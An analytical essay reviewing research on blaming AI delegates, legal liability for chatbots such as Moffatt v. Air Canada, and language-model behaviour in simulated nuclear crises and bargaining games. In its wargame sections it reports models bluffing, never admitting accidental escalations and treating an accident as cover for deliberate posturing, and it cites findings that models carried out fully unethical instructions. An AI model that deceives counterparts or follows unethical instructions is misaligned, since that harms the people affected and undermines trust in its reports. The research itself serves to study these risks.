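Delegates can attract blame even when they have almost no real choice. In Oexl and Grossman (2013), *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, some delegates could choose only between two unfair splits. Receivers still punished these delegates more, and the decision-makers less, than when the decision-maker chose directly. Delegates who only started a random draw did not attract the extra punishment. It may therefore be more convincing to blame a language model that picks its own arguments and deadlines than a script that prints the dealer's limit.

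Delegating only the announcement can backfire. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott (2018) ran a similar experiment in which the decision-maker always chose the split but a spokesperson might announce it. Whoever announced an unfair split chose one of two prepared messages, expressing either emotional regret or practical need. When receivers could punish the two players separately, they punished both more after the message of regret, apparently because they saw it as an attempt to shift blame. The sender's role made no difference in itself, but spokespeople chose regret more often. When receivers had to punish both players equally, the wording no longer mattered.

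If the dealer set the $900 price and told its agent to hold firm, the agent is in the spokesperson's position. Its warm apology for a price it had no power to change could make customers angrier with the dealer.

### When the delegate is a machine

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures how an audience treats a principal who withdraws an AI agent's public threat or offer. The closest studies deal with mistakes, failed conversations and selfish decisions.

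In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 people in Germany solved logic puzzles, and a correct answer earned money for someone else. Each participant could submit their own answers or rely on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm with the same error rate in the other. The person whose money was at stake could then raise or lower the participant's pay by up to €4.

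| Average change in pay after a wrong answer | Participant used own work | Participant delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate was a person | +7.29 | +8.26 |
| Delegate was an algorithm | +8.53 | +12.96 |

People were significantly more generous when an algorithm had failed than when the participant had failed personally. Their generosity did not differ significantly between the participant's own failure and a human delegate's. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may make it easier to escape punishment. However, a rough calculation from their figures suggests that the difference between the algorithm and human-delegate effects, about 3.5 units, could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2).

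This result also seems to conflict with the one from Zurich, where a human delegate gave much better protection than a die. The kind of failure may explain the difference, because a human delegate who gets a puzzle wrong hasn't made a guilty choice that people could blame. The dealer could disavow the agent by describing either an error ("the software misread its instructions") or a choice ("the software decided to play hard").

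People may blame software even for messages it did not write. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), students tried to agree by text message on which people should get places in a lifeboat. Their partner secretly worked for the researchers and refused to agree in half of the conversations. Some pairs used an app that suggested AI-generated replies, and others used WhatsApp. After failed conversations, students assigned their partner 83.5% of the responsibility if they had used WhatsApp and 64% if they had used the app with AI suggestions. App users also trusted their partner more. After successful conversations, the app made no significant difference to how students assigned responsibility.

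The partner never used the suggested replies, so the AI contributed nothing to the stubbornness that students partly blamed on it. A dealer who personally typed the ultimatum might get the same benefit from an "AI-assisted" label. But there were only 24 failed conversations in each group, and the two apps differed in other ways.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a test in which a human and an AI swapped roles in a hacking scenario. When both had a medium level of autonomy, participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking. This suggests that an agent that sends an ultimatum on its own initiative would take more blame than one that only drafts it.

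An adviser gives less cover. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants paid money to punish people who had behaved selfishly. They punished less when the person had followed selfish advice, and it made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human. However, they considered people who had followed an AI more responsible than those who had followed a human. A dealer who personally calls $900 final on software's recommendation will probably get no more sympathy than one who followed bad advice from a human consultant.

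These studies make it plausible that customers would partly excuse the dealer, but they can't show by how much. The people in the studies had usually suffered the harm themselves and were judging something that had already happened, whereas the dealer's other customers are bystanders who mainly want to know whether the dealer will stick to the next price it calls final. The principals in the studies also didn't ask to be excused, and asking may change how people judge them.

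### Whether the agent really overstepped

People often fail to give software the instructions they meant to give. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues put 460 people into groups of four in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*. Each person had 40 coins, and each group had ten rounds to pay 80 coins into a common fund. If a group fell short, its members had a 50% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Some people played for themselves, while others programmed an agent that they could not adjust during the game.

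When players could contribute 0, 2 or 4 coins per round, groups with agents contributed about 92 coins on average, more than they needed, and about 80 in a second game after reprogramming their agents. When players could choose any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, and groups with agents did significantly worse. Terrucha and colleagues attribute narrow failures to imprecise programming that nobody could correct in time, so principals who say their agent didn't do what they wanted will often be telling the truth.

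Disavowing an agent is also convenient for people who wanted what it did. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* summarises experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues, published in 2025, in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine. Over 80% cheated when they only had to set a goal, and fewer did when they had to set explicit rules. The language models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions.

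A principal who sets only a goal, such as "get the best price you can", never has to write down an embarrassing instruction. If the agent then invents a rival buyer or a false deadline, the principal can truthfully say that nobody told it to. But audiences may come to see vague instructions as a deliberate choice, and a principal who gave them in order to have this excuse would deserve most of the blame.

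*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes an earlier experiment in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed, although other studies found more selfishness and cheating when people delegated. An audience that knows only that a principal used an agent therefore has little reason to assume either good or bad intentions, and would learn much more from seeing the instructions the principal gave.

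### Blaming the agent out loud

Leaders who openly shift blame tend to get less public support than those who accept it. In survey experiments, Miller and Reeves (2021, *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?*) found that elected executives who took responsibility for a crisis won more support than those who blamed someone else, because people viewed their leadership more favourably.

This need not contradict the experiment in Zurich. Decision-makers there said nothing, and the receivers could see who had chosen the unfair split. The executives asked the public to blame someone else, which may have looked weak or evasive. The two results suggest that a dealer should make the facts easy to find but not use them as an excuse. For example, a dealer could say, "Our software called that price final when it shouldn't have. That's our mistake, and you can have it for $850." This lets customers know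 that the ultimatum was unauthorised while accepting responsibility for it. This combination has not been tested against a plain disavowal.

A principal might also try to distance itself from the failed ultimatum by replacing the agent. Research on national leaders suggests that this would only partly work. In a study by Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, 1,804 Americans read about a dispute between two unnamed countries and judged how likely one of them was to stand firm. On average, they put the chance at 80% if that country had stood firm in earlier disputes and 35% if it had backed down.

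Renshon and colleagues also varied whether the country had changed leaders since then. When leaders had complete control over foreign policy, past behaviour moved the estimate by 51 points under the same leader and by 28 under a new one, so more than half of the reputation stayed with the country. Having the same leader added about 24 points to the effect when leaders had complete control and 16 when they had very little. They argue that this is because reputations attach to whoever has the most influence over the decision.

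On this reasoning, a retailer that replaces its chatbot after a failed bluff will keep part of the bad reputation. It will keep more if suppliers think its managers set the chatbot's prices. If they think the chatbot set the prices itself, more of the bad reputation will attach to the software, which could hurt other firms that use the same model. Feier and colleagues mention an extreme case of misdirected blame. After a self-driving car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers unconnected with the accident.

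### What the law lets a principal take back

The law rarely stops anyone from withdrawing a threat. If a dealer's agent says $900 is the final price and the dealer then sells for $850, the buyer has no grounds to sue. A promise that the other side has relied on is much harder to disavow.

Air Canada tried to disavow its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called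 it "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, but it shows that the argument may get little sympathy.

American contract law also holds people, by default, to the agreements their software makes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because electronic agents made it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person it would bind. Anthropic's remark that legal frameworks for AI agents did not yet exist is only partly right, because rules written for much simpler software already cover the basic question of who is bound.

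The Uniform Act includes a right to undo some errors, but it mainly protects humans who deal with machines. A person who accidentally orders eleven espresso machines from a shop's automated system can cancel if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The person must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The rule does not apply when the shop's own agent makes the mistake or when two AI agents deal with each other. In those cases the ordinary law of mistake applies, which usually gives more relief to a party whose error the other side should have noticed.

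The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) takes a similar approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other side may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

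Suppose the dealer's agent sells the machine for $90 because it has dropped a zero. The buyer should realise something has gone wrong, so the dealer has a good chance of escaping the contract. If the agent accepts $850 when its minimum was $870, the buyer has no reason to suspect anything and the dealer is probably bound. The law therefore helps with absurd mistakes but not much with the plausible concessions that a principal is more likely to regret.

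Blaming software can also be an admission. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, discuss a lawsuit in which families allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny patients care. The company denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. It does not blame the algorithm, perhaps because doing so would admit what the families allege. Killoran and Park argue that public anger at an AI is useful if it leads investigators to the people who designed and deployed it, and that courts ask which people made which decisions.

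### Machine error as an excuse between states

When one government blames a machine error for an incident with another, that claim may determine whether the incident becomes a war. Suppose armed underwater drones patrolling a country's waters mistake two passing foreign warships for attackers and sink them. The country says its drones malfunctioned. The other government has to decide whether to believe this, and whether to respond with force even if it does.

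International lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake excuses the country. On a strict reading of the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence only if an armed attack actually occurs, so the sinking is unlawful however carefully the country tested its drones. Others would excuse a mistake that was honest and reasonable. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible for such a factual mistake. Several other governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, seemed to agree. The lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively supported a narrow version of the excuse, for split-second defensive reactions.

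Both views developed around human decisions. For a drone, the reasonable decision has to come earlier, when the state trains, tests and deploys the system. A strict test could require the state, before deployment, to hire hackers to attack the drones and to try them against other autonomous systems. Otherwise, two countries' drones might escalate by themselves. For example, one side's drone might jam the sonar of the other's, which might fire a warning shot, and the first might respond with missiles, although neither government wanted a fight.

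States can also plead *force majeure*, an irresistible or unforeseen event beyond their control. But this defence fails if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it, and a government that sends out armed drones has arguably done so. It may have a better case if it tested the drones carefully and a rival then secretly tampered with them.

The victim may want to accept the excuse even if it isn't a valid legal defense. It can tell its own public that nobody meant to attack, which makes restraint look less like weakness. But if victims always accept this excuse, a government can sink a ship deliberately, see how its rival reacts, and blame the software. The victim therefore has reason to ask for evidence that a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to give. The country that owns the drones could contact the victim immediately, hand over the drones' records, pay compensation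 and withdraw the whole fleet for testing. Withdrawing the fleet is probably the most convincing, because a government that had just started a war on purpose would want to keep its weapons in the water.

Disavowing the agent is especially difficult for a state that relies on automation to make its threats believable. If the automated Russian system in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario fired by mistake at a lesser target, Russia could prevent retaliation only by persuading its enemies that the government had not wanted the strike. It would also have to switch the machine off to show that it meant this, and would then lose the automatic threat.

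## Whether language models back down in simulated crises

A government would have less to disavow if its software backed down whenever the government would have. This matters even if language models never control a weapon. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but models may still shape the assessments and options those humans receive, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

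Early experiments, on models now long out of date, were discouraging. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames between invented nations, in rare cases to the point of using nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China.

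### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models lead rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta had a much larger army and 347 warheads.

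On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal and an action. The signal publicly declared what the model would do, but the action did not have to match it. Both sides moved at the same time. Afterwards each could see what the other had signalled and done, and a record of the last five turns helped it judge whether its opponent kept its word.

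The models chose from 30 actions. Payne gave each one a value, but the models saw only names and descriptions. The table shows some of the actions.

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender completely |
| −15 | Cease military activities and propose a ceasefire |
| −5 | Make a symbolic gesture of restraint |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 80 | Launch a full-scale conventional assault |
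| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Strike a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres with nuclear weapons |

### Less violence, but no concessions

No model chose any of the eight actions below zero, even when it was about to lose. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line, which they did 45 times (6.9% of all actions). Claude opened one game this way after reading that its enemy was about to strike first. It wrote that "acting on potentially flawed intelligence could trigger the very nuclear exchange" it was trying to prevent.

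The models sometimes de-escalated under pressure. After a nuclear-level action (125 or higher), the opponent de-escalated on the next turn 25% of the time. The rate was lower after actions at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike, but Payne gives it as 18% in one passage and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another. Explicit conditional threats preceded a de-escalation in 77 of 285 cases (27%).

These models therefore usually stood firm against each other's threats, whereas British MPs became somewhat more willing to retreat when a nuclear threat was automated. But Payne does not compare the 25% with how often opponents de-escalated after conventional actions, so although nuclear threats usually failed, we can't tell whether they made opponents more or less likely to back down.

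Models also did not carry out many of their threats. Payne counted an action as matching the signal if the two were less than about 50 points apart.

| Percentage of turns | Action matched the signal | Action was milder | Action was harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7 | 10.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 25.8 | 24.2 |

The model chose its signal and its action in the same phase of its turn, before the opponent could respond to either. When the action was milder than the signal, the model had therefore been bluffing from the outset rather than backing down under pressure.

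GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats and Claude made 34, but GPT-5.2 often did not act on its threats. These bluffs had consequences because opponents kept track of them. In one game, Claude wrote that its opponent had "bluffed on nuclear posturing twice" and called it a systematic bluffer.

### How GPT-5.2 changed under a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. GPT-5.2 lost all four of those it played against other models. It tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed, and it often held back even when it recognized that it was losing. The median of its highest action in each game was 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward without using them.

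In the other twelve games, the models were told of a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games, and its median highest action rose to 900. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight, compared with 17% of its games without a deadline. Claude and Gemini were about as aggressive on average with a deadline as without one.

In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 of 20 but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into an all-out nuclear attack. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks resulted from accidents of this kind, and Gemini was the only model that chose one deliberately.

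Payne suggests that the restraint came from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a training method that rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. If raters disliked aggressive answers, GPT-5.2 may have learned to avoid escalation unless the alternative was certain defeat. In a game over mining rights, the side with more territory on turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and used a nuclear weapon.

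The deadlines came with different stories, though, and Payne acknowledges that this makes the deadlines' effect hard to isolate. One deadline scenario said that the side that hesitated would face total annihilation, and another said that defeat would end the nation's independence. GPT-5.2 may have responded to these descriptions as well as to the deadlines.

Alarming language is probably not the whole explanation. Jensen and colleagues asked the same model, GPT-5.2, single questions about what a state should do in a crisis. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use by only 4.2 percentage points. However, the effect might be different for a model that has spent ten turns losing ground.

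A deadline could have the opposite effect in a negotiation where both sides want a deal. GPT-5.2 escalated to avoid finishing behind at the deadline, whereas a house buyer whose offer expires on Friday would have to concede to avoid ending up with no house.

### Rivals who were watching

The models often cited something like audience costs as a reason for standing firm. In the game between two copies of Claude, one copy identified a dangerous spiral on both sides but still chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, on the grounds that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve." In another game, Claude wrote that it could not appear weak "with regional and global powers watching this confrontation".

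Payne concludes that models bring up credibility and reputation spontaneously, but the scenario prompts in the appendices make this doubtful. The prompt given to both leaders in that second game included the words "Regional and global powers are watching this confrontation as a definitive test", which Claude repeated almost word for word. A prompt about an alliance stated that "backing down or appearing weak will trigger a reassessment of security commitments" by three watching allies. The leaders' profiles also encouraged concern about appearing strong, with Alpha's president described as "acutely aware of the need to project strength".

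The rules of the game, as Payne describes them, included no allies who could defect and no voters who could punish a leader, so the audience existed only in the prompt. The models may have believed in it, or they may have written what a leader in such a story would be expected to say. Their private reasoning cannot settle this, because they also wrote it on request, like the off-the-record answers in the simulated debates.

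The models did not need an imaginary audience to refuse concessions, and having one did not make every model escalate. The prompt about mining rights mentioned no audience, and the models made no concessions there either. In the alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 read the warnings about appearing weak, yet in 40 turns went no further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns of the same scenario. Measuring the effect of the warnings would require an experiment that removed them and changed nothing else.

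### Accidents that nobody admitted

The game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Only the model that chose the action was told this was an accident, so the escalation looked deliberate to its opponent.

Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. Payne's prompts invited the models to consider telling the other side that an escalation had been unintended, but none ever did. Some tried to exploit the confusion instead. Claude wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident had made it look usefully unpredictable.

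Models attributed an opponent's accidents to its character. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their intentions and overlook their circumstances. But GPT-5.2 had no direct sign that there had been an accident, so it may simply have drawn the most likely conclusion.

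An accidental attack gives a leader an unusually honest way to back down: "We didn't order that strike, and we are pulling back." The models may have expected this to fail, since they had no records to prove it and the opponent had good reason to suspect a trick. Looking dangerous was also an advantage in this game. Whatever the reason, a government could not count on these models to volunteer that an attack was a mistake.

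### Whether conceding could ever pay

The scoring rules, also in the appendices, gave the models very little reason to concede. On each turn, the side with the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side won outright when its lead reached 5 points. Otherwise, the side that was ahead at the end of the last turn won.

Suppose Alpha launches a full-scale conventional assault, with a value of 80. The gap is 20 if Beta answers with artillery and limited air strikes (60), 80 if it returns to the starting line (0), and 95 if it proposes a ceasefire (−15). If territory depends only on the gap, Beta loses nearly five times as much territory by proposing a ceasefire as by fighting back, and almost a fifth more than by returning to the starting line. The rules also don't describe any way for Alpha to accept the ceasefire.

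Even two peaceful sides could not both do well. In some games, one side began 0.3 points behind and would have lost at the end if both sides had returned to the starting line on the first turn and stayed there. Restraint reduced the damage to a side's own forces and the risk of an accident, but victory depended on territory.

Escalation could reverse a losing position. In the game between two copies of Claude, one copy fell to −3.95, close to defeat. On turn 7 it threatened the other's cities (850) while the other made a lesser nuclear threat (350), and the copy that had been losing won outright.

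Payne offers two explanations for the unused concessions. Training may have taught models to escalate but not to give in, or the models may have treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The scoring is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. The models did not see the numerical values, but they saw how territory shifted after each turn and could learn that milder actions lost territory.

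This also limits what we can learn about bargaining from Payne's games, in which one side's gain was always the other's loss. Unlike in the house sale, there was no deal that both sides wanted, so refusing to give way could not cause an impasse. Never conceding in these games could therefore reflect either stubbornness or a correct reading of the rules.

The scoring explains GPT-5.2's behaviour less well. Without a deadline, the model repeatedly accepted defeat rather than escalate, as if avoiding escalation took priority over winning. Yet it never made even a symbolic gesture of restraint, which would have set it back only slightly more than returning to the starting line. Something other than the incentive to win must have kept it from doing so.

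### What the models had read

Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Reddie, a wargaming expert at the University of California, Berkeley, think the cause may lie in the training texts. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that the classic works on nuclear strategy, such as those of Schelling and Herman Kahn, are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. Scholars have written much less about how to end a war after limited nuclear use, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war.

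Official statements add to the imbalance. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on their enemies believing them. Officials discuss their doubts in private, and those discussions rarely end up in training data. A model may therefore have been trained on many repetitions of Cold War threats but few of the private calculations that kept leaders from carrying them out.

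Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation but do not test it. It fits GPT-5.2's failure to make even symbolic concessions, but fits the differences between the models less well, since their developers presumably all trained them on much of the same strategic literature. Panda and Reddie also read Payne as suggesting that human feedback made the models escalate, whereas Payne hypothesized that it made GPT-5.2 restrained.

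Panda and Reddie's main objection is that games between language models rest on a "category error", because wargames exist to study how people decide under pressure and a game without people cannot do that. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what a president would do. It is a much weaker reason not to use them to learn about AI agents, and Panda and Reddie accept that researchers can learn about the models from such games. Given their criticism and the problem with the scoring, the results support a narrower finding, that three models trained to be helpful did not give ground merely to be agreeable when doing so would have lost them the game.

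### When both sides prefer peace

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games with two versions of GPT-5, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model. Each agent could only attack or do nothing. From best to worst for an agent, the outcomes were attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Each game was a prisoner's dilemma repeated for up to ten periods, and any attack ended it.

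| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents that do not know how long the game will last | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents that know the game will last ten periods | 100% |

The last row resembles GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline. Each agent has reason to attack in the tenth period because there is no future peace to protect. If both expect this, they also have reason to attack in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Several models worked through this argument explicitly, and three quarters of these wars began in the first period.

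Allowing messages made war less common, but probably not because the messages persuaded the other agent. According to Chupilkin's description of the rules, an agent could read the other's messages only in later periods. Without communication, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, compared with 33 of 34 with communication. The entire reduction therefore occurred before either agent had read the other's messages. The agents may have become more peaceful because they expected to be able to talk, or because they had just made a public pledge.

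The messages may have mattered more for keeping the peace that followed. GPT-5 sometimes proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance. This rule would give the other side time to make an offer and the attacker time to reconsider. It would be hard to sustain in this game, since the best response to an announced attack is to attack as well.

The models' relative aggression also seems to have changed between the two experiments. In Chupilkin's games, GPT-5 was the most warlike model, with war in 96.3% of its games, and Sonnet was the least, with no wars in the basic version. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and Claude escalated relentlessly. Because both the model versions and the rewards differed, it would be unwise to call any of these models hawkish or dovish on the basis of one game.

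In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small open models played ten rounds of four games, with or without exchanging a sentence before each round. One of the games, Snowdrift, has the same payoff order as chicken.

| Result of a round of Snowdrift | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both give way | 48% | 75% |
| One gives way | 27% | 18% |
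| Neither gives way | 25% | 6% |

With this experiment's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), rational players who randomised in a single round would both hold firm 44% of the time. The models both held firm less often than that even when they could not communicate, and rarely did so when they could exchange messages, although the messages were not binding.

Much of the improvement came from messages largely stopping two of the four models from switching moves. Without messages, these two changed their move in nearly every round, often in step with each other, so they clashed every other round without having decided to stand firm. In the other two models, the share of moves that gave way rose more modestly, from 77% to 83% in one and from 70% to 82% in the other.

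Lorè and colleagues were mainly interested in how often agents switched moves. Across all four games, the share of moves that differed from the agent's previous move fell from 63.8% to 18.9% when agents could talk. An agent that switches less often is more predictable, but it could be consistently refusing to give way. Talking mostly helped agents in these games settle into giving way together, but it might lead them to keep repeating their demands in a dispute where each side has already announced one.

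### Cooperative explanations for coercive choices

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four simulations, including a confrontation over Taiwan and a dispute over Greenland. In each round, the player for each country or organisation chose one economic, one security and one diplomatic action from a list. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The models' explanations for their choices were mainly about stability, cooperation and reducing risk.

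This does not necessarily contradict Payne's result, because a model can describe a threat in cooperative language. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the explanations, and its most common label covered both avoiding escalation and deterring an adversary. In one of Payne's games, Claude argued that threatening the enemy's cities "may shock them into recognizing the catastrophic trajectory we're on". That explanation could have received the same label.

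The models' actions are hard to interpret. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, but severe actions were not always hostile. The most severe diplomatic option for the United States was to lift all tariffs on Chinese goods, which would be a major concession. A higher average severity score could therefore mean either that a government was escalating or that it was giving in.

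The models also had no separate opponent to give in to, because a single prompt asked each model to choose for every country in both rounds. The students discussed the results of the first round before they began the second. This difference may be one reason why the models resembled the students less in the second round.

Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger test, collecting about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from eight models. In the questions about escalation, the models advised a nuclear-armed state either to do nothing or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers.

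Payne's models were more aggressive, particularly with threats, but by much less than the headline figures suggest. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but each game contains many decisions, and a game counts if it includes a single strike. One of Payne's tables lists 28 actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides also chose such an action on the last turn of every game, such actions would make up about 11% of all actions.

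The benchmark also shows that a single game is weak evidence of how a model behaves. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Each of Payne's pairings played a given scenario only about once, so the crisis might have gone differently if Claude and Gemini had played the alliance scenario again.

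None of the escalation options allowed a state to offer a compromise, so the benchmark cannot measure concessions in a crisis. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options and write their own. Models wrote their own option in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. They did so in only 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Models can evidently propose a middle course, at least when nobody has threatened them yet.

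### Why the experiments disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that their results hardly conflict. The table compares the features that matter most for backing down.

| | Was there an opponent? | Could a side give ground? | Was peace better for both than fighting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Yes, for up to 40 turns | Yes, in eight ways | No, one side's gain was the other's loss |
| Chupilkin | Yes, for up to ten periods | Only by not attacking | Yes |
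| Lorè and colleagues | Yes, for ten rounds | Yes, by giving way in Snowdrift | Yes |
| Solopova and colleagues | No, one model chose for everyone | Yes, through some diplomatic options | No score |
| Jensen and colleagues | No | Only by not escalating | No score |

The last column probably explains the most about why the results differ. Payne's models could send each other public statements every turn, just as Chupilkin's could, but they had nothing to agree on. Communication was associated with restraint in the two experiments where restraint was rewarded.

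Models' responses also depend on how the decision is presented. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models made a choice when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of this work, some models were also far less likely to recommend a strike when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Models may play to win when the decision is presented as a game and respond more cautiously when it is presented as real.

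None of these experiments tests the situation that matters most for a negotiator, in which the model has publicly made a demand, the other side has refused, and both would now gain from a compromise. Researchers could adapt Payne's simulation to test this by letting the two sides agree on a ceasefire that gives each more than it would expect from fighting on, and by running half the games without the sentences about watching allies. If the models then made concessions, the original result was mostly a product of the scoring. If they refused the ceasefire even with no audience in the prompt, Panda and Reddie's suspicion about the training texts would be much better supported.

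## How language models concede in commercial bargaining

Commercial bargaining offers a compromise that leaves both sides better off, which Payne's nuclear crises lacked. An agent that never concedes can miss that compromise, and one that concedes too readily gives away money its principal could have kept. In experiments, language models make both mistakes, sometimes within the same model.

### How to measure a concession

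*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, but neither knew the other's limit.

The *opening anchor* is a side's first offer, and the *concession curve* is the path its later offers take. The *surplus* is the gain the two sides can divide, here the $10,000 between their limits. If the house sells for $228,500, the seller's *share of surplus* is 35% and the buyer's is 65%. The *deal rate* is the percentage of negotiations that end in agreement. It is most informative when researchers count only negotiations in which a deal was possible, because every failure is then an impasse.

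*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with simple programs that, with each new offer, give up a fixed percentage of the gap between their last offer and their limit. The table shows the offers of a seller that opens at $240,000 under three such rules.

| Offer | Concedes 1% each time | Concedes 10% each time | Concedes 30% each time |
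|---|---|---|---|
| First | $240,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Second | $239,850 | $238,500 | $235,500 |
| Third | $239,702 | $237,150 | $232,350 |
| Fourth | $239,554 | $235,935 | $230,145 |
| Fifth | $239,409 | $234,842 | $228,602 |

The 30% seller takes three offers to reach a price the buyer can pay, and the 10% seller takes five. The 1% seller would still be asking for about $238,700 on its tenth offer. All three have the same mandate, but a buyer who sees only the 1% seller's offers could easily conclude that the seller's limit is $239,000.

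### More deals or better terms

A firm agent gets better terms when it reaches a deal but may reach fewer deals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) describes the largest test of this trade-off, an MIT competition in which 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents. They practised on the sale of a used lamp. In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Every agent met every other agent twice, and the competition produced 180,098 negotiations.

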